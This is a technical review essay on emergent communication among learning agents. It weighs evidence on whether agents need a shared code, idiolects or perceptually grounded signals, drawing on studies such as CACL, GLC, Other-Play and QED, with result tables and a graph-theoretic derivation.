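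An earlier version of the method, in Lo and Sengupta's *Learning to Ground Decentralized Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (2022), had no window. It counted all messages in a trajectory as positives of one another, which pushes agents to repeat one message for a whole episode. The agents still did better than agents with autoencoders on two tasks. Lo and Sengupta inferred a common language because the messages formed fewer and better-separated clusters, and they offered this language as "one plausible explanation" of the improvement. Clusters are weak evidence of agreement, because a code that distinguishes fewer situations also produces fewer clusters. The later study used a much more direct test, protocol symmetry.

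### Results on three tasks

Lo and colleagues used the grid search, which they call Find-Goal, and two other tasks. In Predator-Prey, four predators have to surround two prey on a 7-by-7 grid. The team gains 10 points for a capture and loses half a point for a failed attempt. In Traffic-Junction, five cars cross an intersection, and each can only drive or brake. An episode succeeds if no cars collide.

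The researchers compared CACL with autoencoding and three baselines, running each method with six random seeds. One baseline had no communication. Another, DIAL, passed gradients from receivers back to senders. The third, positive listening, trained each receiver to act differently when it got messages than when the messages were set to zero.

| Method | Symmetry, Predator-Prey | Symmetry, Find-Goal | Symmetry, Traffic-Junction | Episodes with both prey caught |
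|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACL | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 67% |
| Autoencoding | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 52% |
| Positive listening | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 50% |
| DIAL | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 33% |
| No communication | – | – | – | 48% |

CACL had the most symmetric messages and the best performance on every task. Autoencoding was the strongest baseline. CACL's lead was largest in Find-Goal, where each robot sees the least of the grid and most needs information from the others. CACL agents also learned faster. These results would be expected if a shared code makes coordination easier and better.

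The success rates in Predator-Prey are uncertain because each rests on only 60 episodes, ten from each of six training runs. CACL succeeded in 40 episodes and autoencoding in 31. Lo and colleagues report a standard deviation across runs of about 8 percentage points for both methods. With ten episodes per run, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 15 points, so the reported figures are probably standard errors. If so, the 15-point gap between the methods is less than one and a half times its own standard error, and six more runs could easily shrink it.

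In *SCALE-COMM*, Abouelyazid and Hammad (2026) reran both methods on the same three tasks with five seeds, as baselines for their own method. In Find-Goal, CACL agents needed about 175 steps and agents with autoencoders about 215. Another group therefore reproduced the original study's ranking, at least on the task with the largest difference.

### What the messages contain

Lo and colleagues trained small classifiers on the Find-Goal messages to find out what the messages conveyed. One classifier predicted whether the sender could see the goal. Another used only messages from senders that could see the goal, and predicted whether it was in the middle of the grid or in one of the four corners. Guessing among these five regions would be right 20 per cent of the time.

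| Method | Goal visible or not | Region of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| CACL | 97.8% | 91% |
| Autoencoding | 99.8% | 76% |
| Positive listening | 98.9% | 78% |
| DIAL | 99.5% | 68% |

CACL messages were a much better guide than the others to where the goal was, as Lo and colleagues point out, but a slightly worse guide to whether the sender could see it. Both differences grew with a simpler, one-layer classifier. It identified the right region from CACL messages 79 per cent of the time, against 48 to 54 per cent for the others, but was correct about whether the goal was visible only 88 per cent of the time, against 94 to 97 per cent.

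The contrastive loss probably explains both results. The goal stays in one place during an episode and moves between episodes, so encoding its location makes messages from one episode similar to each other and different from the rest. But at any moment, one robot may see the goal while another does not, and the loss blurs this distinction by making their messages more similar.

Another comparison supports the same conclusion. Lo and colleagues measured how similar messages were when the goal was in one corner and when it was further along the diagonal. The similarity fell steadily with distance for CACL but not for autoencoding. An autoencoder only has to reproduce the agent's own small view, which doesn't particularly require encoding the goal's position on the whole grid.

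A robot that hears where the goal is can head straight for it, but one that hears only that another robot has found it has to keep searching. Lo and colleagues use this difference to explain why CACL agents finish Find-Goal sooner. The explanation is good, but it doesn't depend on the robots sharing a code, because robots with idiolects could pass on the same location.

### Whether agreement explains the success

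Lo and colleagues hypothesise that CACL does better because its code is more consistent, but when they present the symmetry scores they claim only a "possible correlation" with performance and speed. Their caution is justified, because the four methods with a channel differ in many ways besides symmetry, and the scores and success rates are not closely correlated.

In Predator-Prey, agents trained with autoencoding had a symmetry of 0.89 and caught both prey in 31 of 60 episodes. Agents trained for positive listening had a symmetry of only 0.66 but caught both in 30. DIAL agents had the same symmetry as the positive-listening agents but did so in only 20, while agents that did not communicate did so in 29. Most of the apparent relationship between symmetry and success on this task therefore depends on a single method, CACL.

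Even the gap between 0.89 and 0.66 may be partly an artefact, because the methods may have different chance levels. The agents with autoencoders may not have agreed much more than the others, so the comparison is weaker evidence against the hypothesis too.

Traffic-Junction provides little evidence for this view. CACL reached its highest symmetry there, 0.98, but its lead in success was small. Lo and colleagues explain that the cars could do well without communicating. This is a reasonable defence of the hypothesis, because no code can help much with a task that hardly needs one. But it also means that agents developed the study's most consistent code in the task where a code could help least.

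The results in Find-Goal are more favourable to the shared-code view. Autoencoding was the strongest baseline overall, although its messages identified the goal's region no better than those of positive listening (76 against 78 per cent). Its advantage must therefore come from something else, which may be its higher symmetry (0.85 against 0.49). Another possible explanation is that autoencoded messages describe the rest of the scene, including obstacles and other robots, which the classifiers did not test.

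Lo and colleagues' ablations, which removed parts of CACL one at a time, bear more directly on the question. In one variant for Predator-Prey, they reduced the window to a single time step. Messages that different agents sent at the same moment still counted as positives, so training still pushed the agents towards similar messages, but the predators did poorly. If agreement between agents were the main source of CACL's success, this variant should have kept most of that success.

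The window also makes each agent's messages change gradually over time, which could matter to a receiver that acts on a message one step after it was sent, while the prey and the other predators are moving. In another variant, each message had only one positive instead of many, and the average reward fell to 1.36. Catching both prey brings in about 20. The paper gives the rewards of these variants but not their protocol symmetry, so agreement may have collapsed along with performance. Measuring the symmetry would have been an easy way to check.

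The argument that one code is less to learn also has a problem. Lo and colleagues' agents receive the others' messages joined end to end, and a standard network layer has separate weights for each position. An agent that has learned to read its first neighbour's messages still has to train the weights for its second neighbour's, even if both use the same code. A network that applied the same reading rule to every sender would benefit more from a shared code.

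A better experiment would vary how much the senders' codes agree without changing the information in their messages. Experimenters could give each CACL sender its own fixed scrambling of the four numbers, such as by reordering them or replacing x with 1 − x. Each message would still contain as much information as before, and receivers could learn to undo the scrambling because they know who sent each message. If new receivers learned more slowly or performed worse with scrambled senders, the lack of a shared code would be the likely cause. Lo and colleagues did not run this comparison.

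### Adding reward to the messages

Lo and colleagues tested whether adding reward improves messages learned through contrastive training. They combined CACL with DIAL, so that both the contrastive loss and gradients from the receivers' rewards trained the message head, and did the same with autoencoding. The combined methods did worse on Predator-Prey and Traffic-Junction, and no better on Find-Goal. This agrees with what Lin and colleagues found for autoencoding, although the two studies added reward in different ways.

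Lo and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of training pull the messages in different directions, making them neither good descriptions nor useful instructions. The result also fits an explanation less favorable to the hypothesis, that DIAL trains badly in this setting. DIAL on its own did worse in Predator-Prey than no communication.

The rerun by Abouelyazid and Hammad suggests that reward does not always spoil aligned messages. In Find-Goal, adding DIAL shortened the search from about 175 to 140 steps for CACL, and from 215 to 200 for autoencoding. Lo and colleagues had found no improvement on that task. The results may differ because of implementation or tuning.

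SCALE-COMM, the method that Abouelyazid and Hammad propose, finished Find-Goal in about 120 steps. It includes a contrastive loss between agents that follows CACL, along with several other losses. But its success is little evidence about whether shared codes help, because all its agents use the same encoder and therefore share a code by design. When Abouelyazid and Hammad removed the contrastive alignment, they reported a poorer internal representation (one retrieval score fell from 0.98 to 0.71) but not how well the agents then performed their task.

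### Combining agreement with human language

Du, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide a more useful ablation in *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication*. Their method, GLC, is designed to produce messages that are short, effective and understandable to people. It combines autoencoding with two other kinds of training. One is a contrastive loss from CACL, which they include "to ensure consistency and mutual intelligibility among all agents".

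An agent in GLC first compresses its observation into discrete symbols totaling 32 bits per step. Another network turns the symbols into a list of 256 numbers, and both additional losses apply to this list. The contrastive loss uses a five-step window and a temperature of 0.1, as in CACL, but counts only other agents' messages as positives. It therefore targets agreement between agents more purely than CACL's loss does, because it doesn't directly reward an agent for sending messages similar to its own recent ones.

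The other loss ties the symbols to English. Du and colleagues had agents run by GPT-4, a large language model, play the same tasks and talk to one another. They recorded about 1,400 to 1,900 examples per task of what these agents saw, did and said, and converted each English message into 256 numbers. Whenever a GLC agent is in a recorded situation, training moves its message towards the recorded English one. GPT-4 is needed only to produce the examples. Unlike in CACL, reward also shapes the messages.

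Du and colleagues tested GLC on an easier version of Predator-Prey, in which three predators on a 5-by-5 grid must each reach a prey that stays still. In the harder of two settings, a predator sees the prey only when standing on the same cell. They also tested it on a bomb-disposal task, in which three agents with different wire cutters move between rooms and must cut coloured wires in the right order. Scores are the average number of steps needed, so lower is better.

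| Method | Predators that see one cell | Predators with a wider view | Bomb disposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLC | 8.7 | 4.5 | 14.9 |
| Autoencoding | 10.6 | 5.4 | 19.4 |
| LangGround (messages tied to English) | 10.8 | 5.3 | 19.1 |
| IC3Net (agents learn when to send) | 15.0 | 5.5 | 20.4 |
| VQ-VIB (a limited set of tokens) | 15.9 | 7.2 | 18.4 |
| No communication | 19.8 | 6.6 | 38.3 |

The advantage also held in larger groups. With eight predators and three prey on a 15-by-15 grid, GLC teams succeeded 79 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for teams with autoencoding. With ten predators and four prey on a 20-by-20 grid, the figures were 72 and 58 per cent. Du and colleagues credit the contrastive loss with keeping the code consistent in large groups. This would fit the argument that a shared code helps more as a group grows, but they did not test the larger groups without that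 loss, so another part of GLC could be responsible.

They did remove the contrastive loss in the small grid where predators see one cell, and the predators then took 11.26 steps instead of 9.13, an increase of 23 per cent. Removing the autoencoder raised the figure to 11.02, and removing the link to English raised it to 10.87. Pressure to agree mattered about as much as either of the other parts. The version without the contrastive loss still had both autoencoding and the link to English, but it did no better than the methods in the table that use only one of them.

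This is the best evidence in either study that training agents towards one another's messages improves coordination, because the rest of the method stayed the same. The result comes from only three seeds, and full GLC scored 8.7 on this task in the main comparison but 9.1 in the ablation, though that difference is much smaller than the effect of removing the loss.

The ablation cannot establish that agreement itself was responsible. Du and colleagues did not measure protocol symmetry or compare different agents' messages for the same observation. Removing the contrastive loss also changed what the messages conveyed. Their similarity to the English examples fell from 0.87 to 0.82, and a score for overlap in wording fell from 0.65 to 0.53. As with CACL, the loss could have helped by making messages more informative about the state all the agents were in.

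Du and colleagues also varied the weight of the contrastive loss while keeping the other weights fixed during training:

| Weight of the contrastive loss | Predators that see one cell | Predators with a wider view | Bomb disposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.62 | 5.28 | 22.93 |
| 0.5 | 9.93 | 5.43 | 20.85 |
| 1 | 10.06 | 5.75 | 21.74 |

In both predator settings, the lowest weight gave the best result. In bomb disposal, a moderate weight was best, which Du and colleagues attribute to the agents' different roles and the more complicated information they must exchange. Some pressure to agree seems to help, but more of it can make coordination slightly worse. A heavy weight may force agents that see different things to send messages that are too similar. In the same state of the world, for example, one agent may have found a red wire and another an empty room, and their partners need a different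 message from each.

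## The view that agents can coordinate without a shared code

Lo and colleagues' agents earn rewards for reaching a goal or catching prey, not for signalling alike. According to the rival view, a team whose members each have their own idiolect can therefore do as well as a team with a shared code, as long as receivers read their partners' messages correctly.

The case is clearest for two agents that take turns to send and receive. Suppose there are K equally likely states. When agent 1 sends and agent 2 receives, their success rate is

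(1/K) Σₓ [ r₂(s₁(x)) = x ]

Here s₁ is agent 1's sending rule and r₂ is agent 2's reading rule. The bracket equals 1 if agent 2 recovers the state x from the message, and 0 otherwise. The formula does not include agent 2's sending rule or agent 1's reading rule, which replace s₁ and r₂ only when the agents swap roles.

The pair therefore learns two codes, one for each direction, and the reward does nothing to make them the same. If every perfect code is equally likely in each direction, the two codes are no more likely to match than those of two separate groups. Something else could still link them, such as layers that an agent's network uses for both sending and reading.

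### Pairs that cannot understand themselves

In practice, the link between sharing a code and coordinating well seems to be weak. In the captioning game of Graesser and colleagues, two agents exchanged eight-bit messages, and each gave an answer before and after the exchange. The researchers rewarded them for how much the messages improved their answers. Any agent could start the conversation, so all of them learned both to send and to read messages. Two agents trained together had a high success rate. When the researchers paired each agent with itself, success fell to 10 per cent, the rate expected from guessing among ten captions.

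In *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2019) found the same pattern in the fruit-and-tools game mentioned earlier. Their agents could talk for up to 20 turns, using ten symbols, before one of them chose a tool. A randomly chosen agent spoke first.

Training partners chose the better tool about 97 per cent of the time. Agents trained without a channel reached 85 to 89 per cent, because some tools are useful for most fruits. An agent paired with a copy of itself reached only 67 per cent, so it would have done better without messages.

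Bouchacourt and Baroni also checked whether the two agents' codes overlapped. They trained a classifier to identify the fruit and tools from conversations in which agent A had the fruit and agent B had the tools. When the agents swapped roles, the classifier did no better than a baseline that ignored the messages. The success that remained when an agent was paired with its copy therefore probably came from general knowledge about tools, not from a partly shared code.

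The result changes with more than two agents. Graesser and colleagues also trained groups of three, four, five, eight and ten, in which every pair played equally often. These agents did as well when paired with themselves as with their training partners. This is good evidence of a shared code, because an agent never received its own messages during training and could hardly have learned to read them unless other agents were sending similar ones.

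### Coordination from separate rooms

*Successful Misunderstandings* goes further, with a sender and a receiver that share only the signal and the reward. The sender sees red or green, and the receiver, in a different environment, opens or closes a switch. Both agents gain 1 point for the right action and lose 1 point for the wrong one. Nobody tells them which action goes with which colour, and the sender never sees what the receiver did. The researchers chose this extreme case to represent agents that perceive the world very differently, such as humans and machines.

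Each agent keeps two sets of totals. As a sender, it adds the reward to the total for that combination of colour seen and signal sent. As a receiver, it adds the reward to the total for that combination of signal received and action taken. It favours choices with higher totals. Agents invent signals when they need them and forget any they haven't used for 20 rounds. Because the two sets of totals are separate, what an agent learns as a sender doesn't affect how it responds to signals as a receiver.

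Suppose that red requires opening the switch and green requires closing it. Agent 1 sends x for red and y for green, but reads x as "close" and y as "open". Agent 2 sends y for red and x for green, but reads x as "open" and y as "close".

| Sender | Sees | Sends | Receiver's action | What the sender would do on receiving that signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Red | x | Opens (right) | Close |
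| Agent 1 | Green | y | Closes (right) | Open |
| Agent 2 | Red | y | Opens (right) | Close |
| Agent 2 | Green | x | Closes (right) | Open |

The two agents never fail, so they cannot tell from their reward that their codes differ. If agent 1 assumes that agent 2 interprets x the same way it does, it will wrongly infer from their success that red requires closing the switch. Agent 2 will make the same mistake about y, so the two would agree but both be wrong about their task.

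The researchers tried several kinds of group and repeated each of the three main set-ups 1,000 times. After 10,000 rounds, they either added an agent or let agents that had been kept apart interact, then ran another 10,000 rounds.

| Agents in the first half | Reward | Intent met | Change at halfway | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.00 | 49% | A third agent joins | 0.80 |
| Three, all interacting | 0.99 | 98% | A fourth agent joins | 0.99 |
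| Three, with one pair kept apart | 0.99 | 50% | That pair can interact | 0.71 |
| Four, in two groups that interact only with each other | 1.00 | about half | Members of the same group can interact | 0.68 |

All the groups earned nearly perfect rewards before the change, but in three of the four set-ups the sender's intent was met only about half the time. The exception was the group of three agents that all interacted with one another. Its alignment score, which compares how agents interpret signals, reached 0.98, and adding a fourth agent caused almost no lasting loss. The researchers report that the same conditions mattered with three states and three actions, and with unequal rewards.

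The other groups succeeded more often than their final rewards suggest. Because a failure costs a point, guessing earns 0 on average, and a reward of 0.80 means success in about 90 per cent of rounds. Pairs that had settled on the same reading of the signals went on to coordinate with the third agent, while pairs with opposite readings accounted for most of the shortfall.

A calculation suggests that the agents in the last two set-ups hardly changed their codes after the restriction ended. Suppose agent 1 has been interacting with agents 2 and 3, which have never met. Both have adapted to agent 1, so they share a code. In half of the runs, this code is the opposite of agent 1's, and agents 2 and 3 always fail when they meet. If the three pairs play equally often, one round in three fails, and the average reward is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. In the other half of the runs, the average reward is 1, so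 the overall average should be 0.67 if no agent relearns. The measured reward was 0.69 soon after the change and 0.71 at the end. The same calculation gives 0.67 for the four agents in two groups, which earned 0.68.

The training schedule may be part of the reason. The agents made fewer and fewer random choices until they stopped at round 5,000, long before they met anyone new. By then they had also built up large totals in favour of their old habits, and continued success with old partners would have offset failures with new ones. So the experiment shows that agents with settled idiolects could not adapt to new partners, but agents that kept exploring might have done better.

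### Why a third agent matters

*Successful Misunderstandings* gives two necessary conditions for a shared code: at least three agents, and interaction between all of them. The following derivation, which is not from that paper or any other study discussed here, explains why the third agent matters and shows that the second condition is stricter than necessary.

Let agent i send by the rule sᵢ and read by the rule rᵢ, and write both rules as lists of which signal goes with which state, so that they can be compared directly. The derivation makes three assumptions:

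- Codes are one-to-one, with exactly one signal for each state and no signals left over.
- Agents that interact always succeed.
- Each agent sends and reads in the same way with all its partners.

Two agents i and j then succeed in both directions exactly when

sᵢ = rⱼ and sⱼ = rᵢ

With only two agents, this gives s₁ = r₂ and s₂ = r₁. It does not require s₁ = s₂, so each agent can keep its own idiolect.

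A third agent that interacts with agents 1 and 2 has only one reading rule, which must fit both of their sending rules, so s₁ = r₃ = s₂. If agents 1 and 2 also interact, agent 1's reading rule must likewise fit the sending rules of agents 2 and 3, so s₂ = r₁ = s₃. All three sending rules are then the same, and each reading rule equals them, so the agents have a shared code.

If agents 1 and 2 never interact, the second step fails. Agents 1 and 2 must still share a code, but agent 3 can send by a different rule, which the other two have learned to read. The three agents with one pair kept apart were in this situation.

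A larger group can be drawn as a network with a line between any two agents that interact. Two agents with a common partner must send alike, so moving two steps along the lines always leads to an agent with the same sending rule. In a ring of five, moving two steps at a time from agent 1 leads to agents 3, 5, 2 and 4, so all five must send alike. They must also read alike, because each agent reads by its neighbours' sending rule. In a ring of four, the same moves lead from agent 1 to agent 3 and back, so agents 1 and 3 can use one code while agents 2 and 4 use another.

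The same argument applies to any odd cycle, meaning a closed loop with an odd number of agents. If a connected group contains one, the agents in the cycle must share a code. Any agent that interacts with one of them must send what that member reads and read what it sends, so it must use the same code. The same applies to that agent's other partners, and so on through the whole group.

If a connected network has no odd cycle, its agents can be split into two sides so that every line runs from one side to the other. Agents on one side can then send by P and read by Q, while those on the other send by Q and read by P, where P and Q are any two perfect codes, and every exchange succeeds. A connected group therefore needs a shared code to communicate without failure exactly when its interaction network contains an odd cycle.

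This means that some groups must agree even though many of their members never interact, as in the ring of five. A large group does not always have to agree, however, because a hundred agents split into two groups, each interacting only with the other, could keep two codes indefinitely. The derivation also explains a result of the four-agent experiment in *Successful Misunderstandings*. Before the restriction ended, members of the same group had never interacted, but they had to send alike because they had the same partners. Their alignment score with each other was 0.86, compared with 0.64 for all four agents.

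### When the assumptions fail

The conclusion need not hold if agents have spare signals, because each agent could then use its own set. This may be why the pairs joined by a third agent did somewhat better than the 0.67 that two opposite codes would allow with only two signals. The agents in those groups finished with 2.75 signals on average, more than the two they needed. Graesser and colleagues' agents had 256 possible messages, enough for separate sets, yet agents in groups of three or more still came to understand their own messages. So something in the learning process must have favoured agreement even where the derivation doesn't require it.

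Agents can also keep their idiolects if they know who is speaking, as the robots in Lo and colleagues' grid search do. All three robots interact, but they can succeed without sharing a code.

The assumption of perfect success matters most in large, sparse networks. In a ring of eleven agents, for example, two opposite types might alternate, each able to read only the other. Because eleven is odd, one pair of neighbours must be of the same type. That pair always fails and the other ten always succeed, so the overall success rate is 91 per cent. Perfect success is impossible with two codes in an odd-numbered ring, but agents that learn by trial and error might settle for this arrangement.

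In *Reinforcement Communication Learning in Different Social Network Structures*, Dubova, Moskvichev and Goldstone (2020) trained groups of ten neural-network agents to choose matching actions. When every agent could play with every other, the group converged on almost the same code. In a ring, agents used different vocabularies when speaking and listening, yet earned more reward than agents in any other network tested. This agrees with the derivation, since a ring of ten has no odd cycle.

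It isn't strong support, though. Dubova and colleagues attribute the difference to local connections, which allow separate dialects to form. They also suspect that the agents in the ring coordinated poorly through their messages and earned much of their reward from the part that encouraged varied actions. Comparing a ring of ten with rings of nine and eleven would better test whether odd cycles matter.

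### Groups that choose their own partners

The experiments so far fixed who could interact with whom. In *Spontaneous emergence of groups and signaling diversity in dynamic networks*, Fulker, Forber and colleagues (2022) let agents learn whom to approach as well as how to signal. In each simulation, 100 agents played a game with two states and two signals for a million rounds. Each agent chose one partner to visit per round and became more likely to return to partners with whom it had succeeded.

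The populations usually split into several groups. Some groups shared a code, but 87 per cent of the 1,000 simulations also contained what Fulker and colleagues call a hybrid group. Half of the agents in a hybrid group send by one code and read by the other, and the rest do the reverse. Agents succeed by visiting the opposite type and avoiding their own, so the group's network has almost no links within either type. This is the same two-sided network as in the derivation, but here the agents formed it themselves.

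Hybrid groups are also stable. An agent that changed its code while its partners kept theirs would earn strictly less, just as it would in a group with a shared code. Agents in an established hybrid group therefore have no reward incentive to move towards a shared code.

Hybrid groups become more common with more states because there are more ways to form them. K states allow K! shared codes but K!(K! − 1)/2 pairs of different codes. Three states therefore allow 6 shared codes and 15 pairs, and four states allow 24 and 276. If all the three-state possibilities were equally likely, 15 out of 21 agents, or 71 per cent, would end up in hybrid groups. Fulker and colleagues found the same percentage in their simulations with three states.

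The population splits into separate groups only if agents have some freedom to avoid unsuitable partners. In one variant, the agents' preferences for past partners never faded, which kept the population well mixed, and it always ended up as a single group.

### Newcomers and fixed teams

Supporters of a shared code can object that idiolects don't work for newcomers. A third agent that joins two agents with opposite codes can't coordinate with both unless it can tell them apart or use extra signals. The problem is hard to spot in advance because the pair's rewards are perfect until someone joins. As a simple precaution, *Successful Misunderstandings* suggests training the pair with a third agent and then removing it.

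This is a strong reply for a team that may gain members, but many teams are fixed. If a drone and a ground vehicle only ever work with each other, no other agent needs to know their codes. Even replacing a broken robot need not cause trouble, because its replacement can run a copy of the same network and so have the same idiolect. The team fails only if the operator gives both robots the same one of the two networks.

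Newcomers also have less difficulty when they can choose whom to interact with. Fulker and colleagues added an untrained agent to populations with established groups. A newcomer that learned quickly whom to visit joined hybrid groups roughly in proportion to their share of the population. One that learned more slowly tended to favour a group with a shared code, except when the rest of the population was evenly split between two opposite shared codes.

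Two codes can even be useful if outsiders are listening. In an evenly balanced hybrid group, half the agents respond to a signal with one action and half with the other. An eavesdropper that sees only the signal, and doesn't know who sent it, learns nothing about what the receiver will do. With a shared code, the same signal always leads to the same action, so an eavesdropper can learn to predict the action.

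## The view that strangers need signals tied to what both can perceive

Agents that trained together can rely on their history, whether they share a code or each have their own idiolect, but a stranger has no part in that history. Perfect agreement within each of two groups doesn't help members of one understand members of the other, because all K! perfect codes earn the same reward and the one each group learns is an accident of its training.

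On the third view, strangers can communicate only through signals that are not arbitrary. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features*, give the example of a customer who shares no language with a shop clerk and raises one finger to ask for one basket of strawberries. This works without prior agreement because both people can see that the number of fingers matches the number of baskets. Besides likeness, a signal can be grounded in the effort it takes, provided that both sides can tell which signals are easy to produce.

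### Training with relabelled partners

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with levers. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers and earn 1 point if they choose the same one. They can only guess, so they succeed one time in ten. Now suppose one lever is worth 0.9 points instead of 1. Agents that train together will settle on one of the nine better levers and earn 1 point with each other, but they will average only 1/9 of a point (0.11) with a stranger that settled on one of the nine separately. If both strangers choose the odd lever out, they earn 0.9 points.

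Their training method, Other-Play, leads agents to the odd lever. It uses the relabellings of a game that leave it unchanged, meaning that the renamed actions have the same consequences and rewards as before. Swapping two of the 1-point levers is such a relabelling, but swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever is not. The agents then maximise

E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

where π₁ and π₂ are the two players' strategies, φ is a relabelling drawn at random, and J is the expected reward. In practice, each agent gets its own random relabelling in every training episode. A strategy that depends on a particular one of the nine equal levers does badly, because the partner's version of it usually points to another lever.

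Hu and colleagues prove that this score equals the reward two players would get if each independently relabelled its own half of the strategy. Renaming everything for both players at once changes nothing, so only the difference between their labels matters. Other-Play therefore trains an agent to play with a stranger that learned the same strategy but chose its labels independently. The proof assumes that the stranger's designer also chose Other-Play.

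The main test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and give hints about colour or rank. The five colours are interchangeable, so Hu and colleagues shuffled their names during training. They trained 12 agents with each method and paired them with one another:

| Training method | Score with training partners | Score with strangers |
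|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.0 | 2.5 |
| Other-Play | 23.9 | 15.3 |
| Ordinary, plus predicting whether cards are playable | 24.1 | 17.7 |
| Other-Play, plus the same prediction | 24.1 | 22.1 |

The prediction task helped strangers about as much as Other-Play did. Hu and colleagues attribute this to agents acting more on facts about the cards, which fits the third view. Twenty members of a board-game club averaged 15.8 points when playing with an agent trained by Other-Play and 9.2 with a conventionally trained one.

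Training in groups was a less convincing remedy. Two separate groups of four agents scored about 20 when they played with each other, against 23 within each group. But the groups used colour hints in quite different ways, and did well together only because they seldom gave them.

Relabelling doesn't remove every arbitrary convention. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This rule treats every colour the same, so shuffling the colour names doesn't affect it, but a stranger has no way to guess it.

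Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, therefore widened the set of relabellings. Their agents search for relabellings that turn one successful strategy into another, even if these don't preserve every detail of the game. In Hanabi, strangers scored 4.0 on average after ordinary training, 8.6 with Other-Play and all 120 colour relabellings, and 21.6 with only 11 learned ones. (The baseline differs from that of Hu and colleagues because the learning method is different.) In a version of the cooking game Overcooked, the learned relabellings raised the score with strangers from 6.7 to 15.8 but lowered the score with training partners from 162 to 28.

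### Why interchangeable symbols leave nothing to say

Other-Play makes a code of arbitrary symbols useless. Suppose one robot must use the signals 0 and 1 to tell another whether the goal is north or south. If the signals are interchangeable, the random relabelling turns the sender's 0 into a 1 half the time. The receiver then gets each signal with probability 1/2 wherever the goal is, so the message carries no information about the goal. With K interchangeable signals, each arrives with probability 1/K in every state, and the receiver can do no better than always choosing the most common state.

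The robots can escape this only if there are differences that both can use. Suppose success earns 1 point, the goal may be north more often than south, and sending signal 1 may lose the robots 0.1 points. The table shows the best success rate strangers can achieve.

| | Both signals are free | Signal 0 is free, signal 1 costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| North and south are equally common | 50% | 50% |
| North 70%, south 30% | 70% (always go north) | 100% |

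A points penalty on one signal is not enough by itself to help the robots communicate. The signals are no longer interchangeable, but north and south still are, so a stranger is as likely to use the penalty-free signal for one as for the other. Both codes lose 0.05 points per round on average. A difference in frequency alone doesn't help either, because it leaves the signals interchangeable.

When both differences are present, the two codes no longer tie. Using the free signal for north loses 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 points per round, leaving 0.97. Using it for south loses 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, leaving 0.93. Two robots that have never met can each work out which code is better if they know the signal penalties and the frequencies.

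The argument applies to a single message between strangers. If they meet more than once, earlier rounds can supply the missing difference. Muglich and colleagues describe a two-round game with three equal levers, in which each player sees the other's first choice. Strangers match one time in three in the first round. If they miss, both can switch to the lever that neither chose, which guarantees a match. With only two levers, a miss leaves none unused, so one player has to switch while the other stays, and strangers cannot tell which of them should switch.

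### Letting cost and frequency choose the code

Bullard and colleagues tested this idea with learning agents. A sender has to convey one of five goals by taking an action, and some actions use more energy than others. How often each goal comes up follows Zipf's law. The most common goal comes up 44 per cent of the time, the second half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on.

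In the easier task there are ten actions, each with its own penalty. The single best code pairs the most common goal with the action that has the smallest penalty, the next most common goal with the next smallest, and so on. Ordinary training often stopped at a slightly worse code, and strangers understood each other only 42 per cent of the time. When Bullard and colleagues kept only the best tenth of the trained strategies, the figure rose to 96 per cent.

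The harder task has 17 actions. One has the lowest cost, and the other 16 form four sets of four, with equal costs within each set. Each of the four rarer goals can be paired with any action in its set, which gives 4⁴ = 256 equally good codes, so keeping the best strategies no longer solves the problem. Strangers who each use one of these codes would always agree on the most common goal, which comes up in 44 per cent of rounds, but would agree on each of the others only a quarter of the time. They should therefore succeed in about 0.44 + 0.56/4 = 58 per cent of rounds. The measured figure was 57 per cent.

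Strangers do better if they treat the four actions in a set as synonyms. The sender may then use any of them, and the receiver reads them all in the same way. Other-Play produces this code if the designer says which actions are interchangeable. Bullard and colleagues' algorithm, quasi-equivalence discovery (QED), finds this out for itself:

1. It trains several sender-receiver pairs separately, at first without any relabelling.
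2. For every two pairs, it looks for a relabelling that turns one pair's strategy into the other's, and keeps those that fit closely.
3. It trains new pairs by Other-Play, using the relabellings found so far.
4. It repeats the last two steps until agents do as well with strangers as with their training partners.

The method works because a relabelled version of an optimal strategy is also optimal, and another training run is just as likely to find it. Differences between successful runs therefore reveal which labels are arbitrary. On the harder task, QED did as well as Other-Play with the correct relabellings supplied:

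| Training method | Success with training partners | Success with strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 24% |
| Ordinary, best tenth only | 96% | 57% |
| Other-Play, relabellings supplied | 93% | 93% |
| QED | 93% | 93% |

Always naming the most common goal would succeed 44 per cent of the time. Strangers with ordinary training did much worse, so their messages were misleading.

Bullard and colleagues also removed the two differences in turn. With equally common goals, QED agents succeeded with strangers 20 per cent of the time, whether or not actions had a cost. When some goals were more common than others and actions had no cost, they succeeded 27 per cent of the time. These results agree with the example of the two robots, except that always naming the most common goal would have succeeded 44 per cent of the time. The training loss probably explains the shortfall, because it rewards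 a receiver with no information for naming each goal as often as it occurs. Such a receiver is right about 28 per cent of the time (the sum of the squared frequencies).

The demonstration is clean, but the problem is very small. The networks had a single layer, and all agents trained with the same costs and frequencies. Agents trained where different goals were common would rank those goals differently and misread each other. Bullard and colleagues also warn that QED may infer the wrong relabellings if training produces imperfect strategies.

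An earlier study, *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (Bullard, Meier and colleagues, 2020), shows how much harder the problem becomes with richer signals. It used simulated robot arms with four joints, which signalled by moving. Common meanings should again go with movements that take little energy. The researchers trained a new observer on some of the senders and tested it on others it had never seen. The table shows results for senders whose original partners had watched the whole movement.

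| Number of meanings | Always naming the most common | Observer sees the whole movement | Observer gets only the energy used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 75% | 97% |
| 5 | 44% | 37% | 76% |
| 10 | 34% | 30% | 61% |

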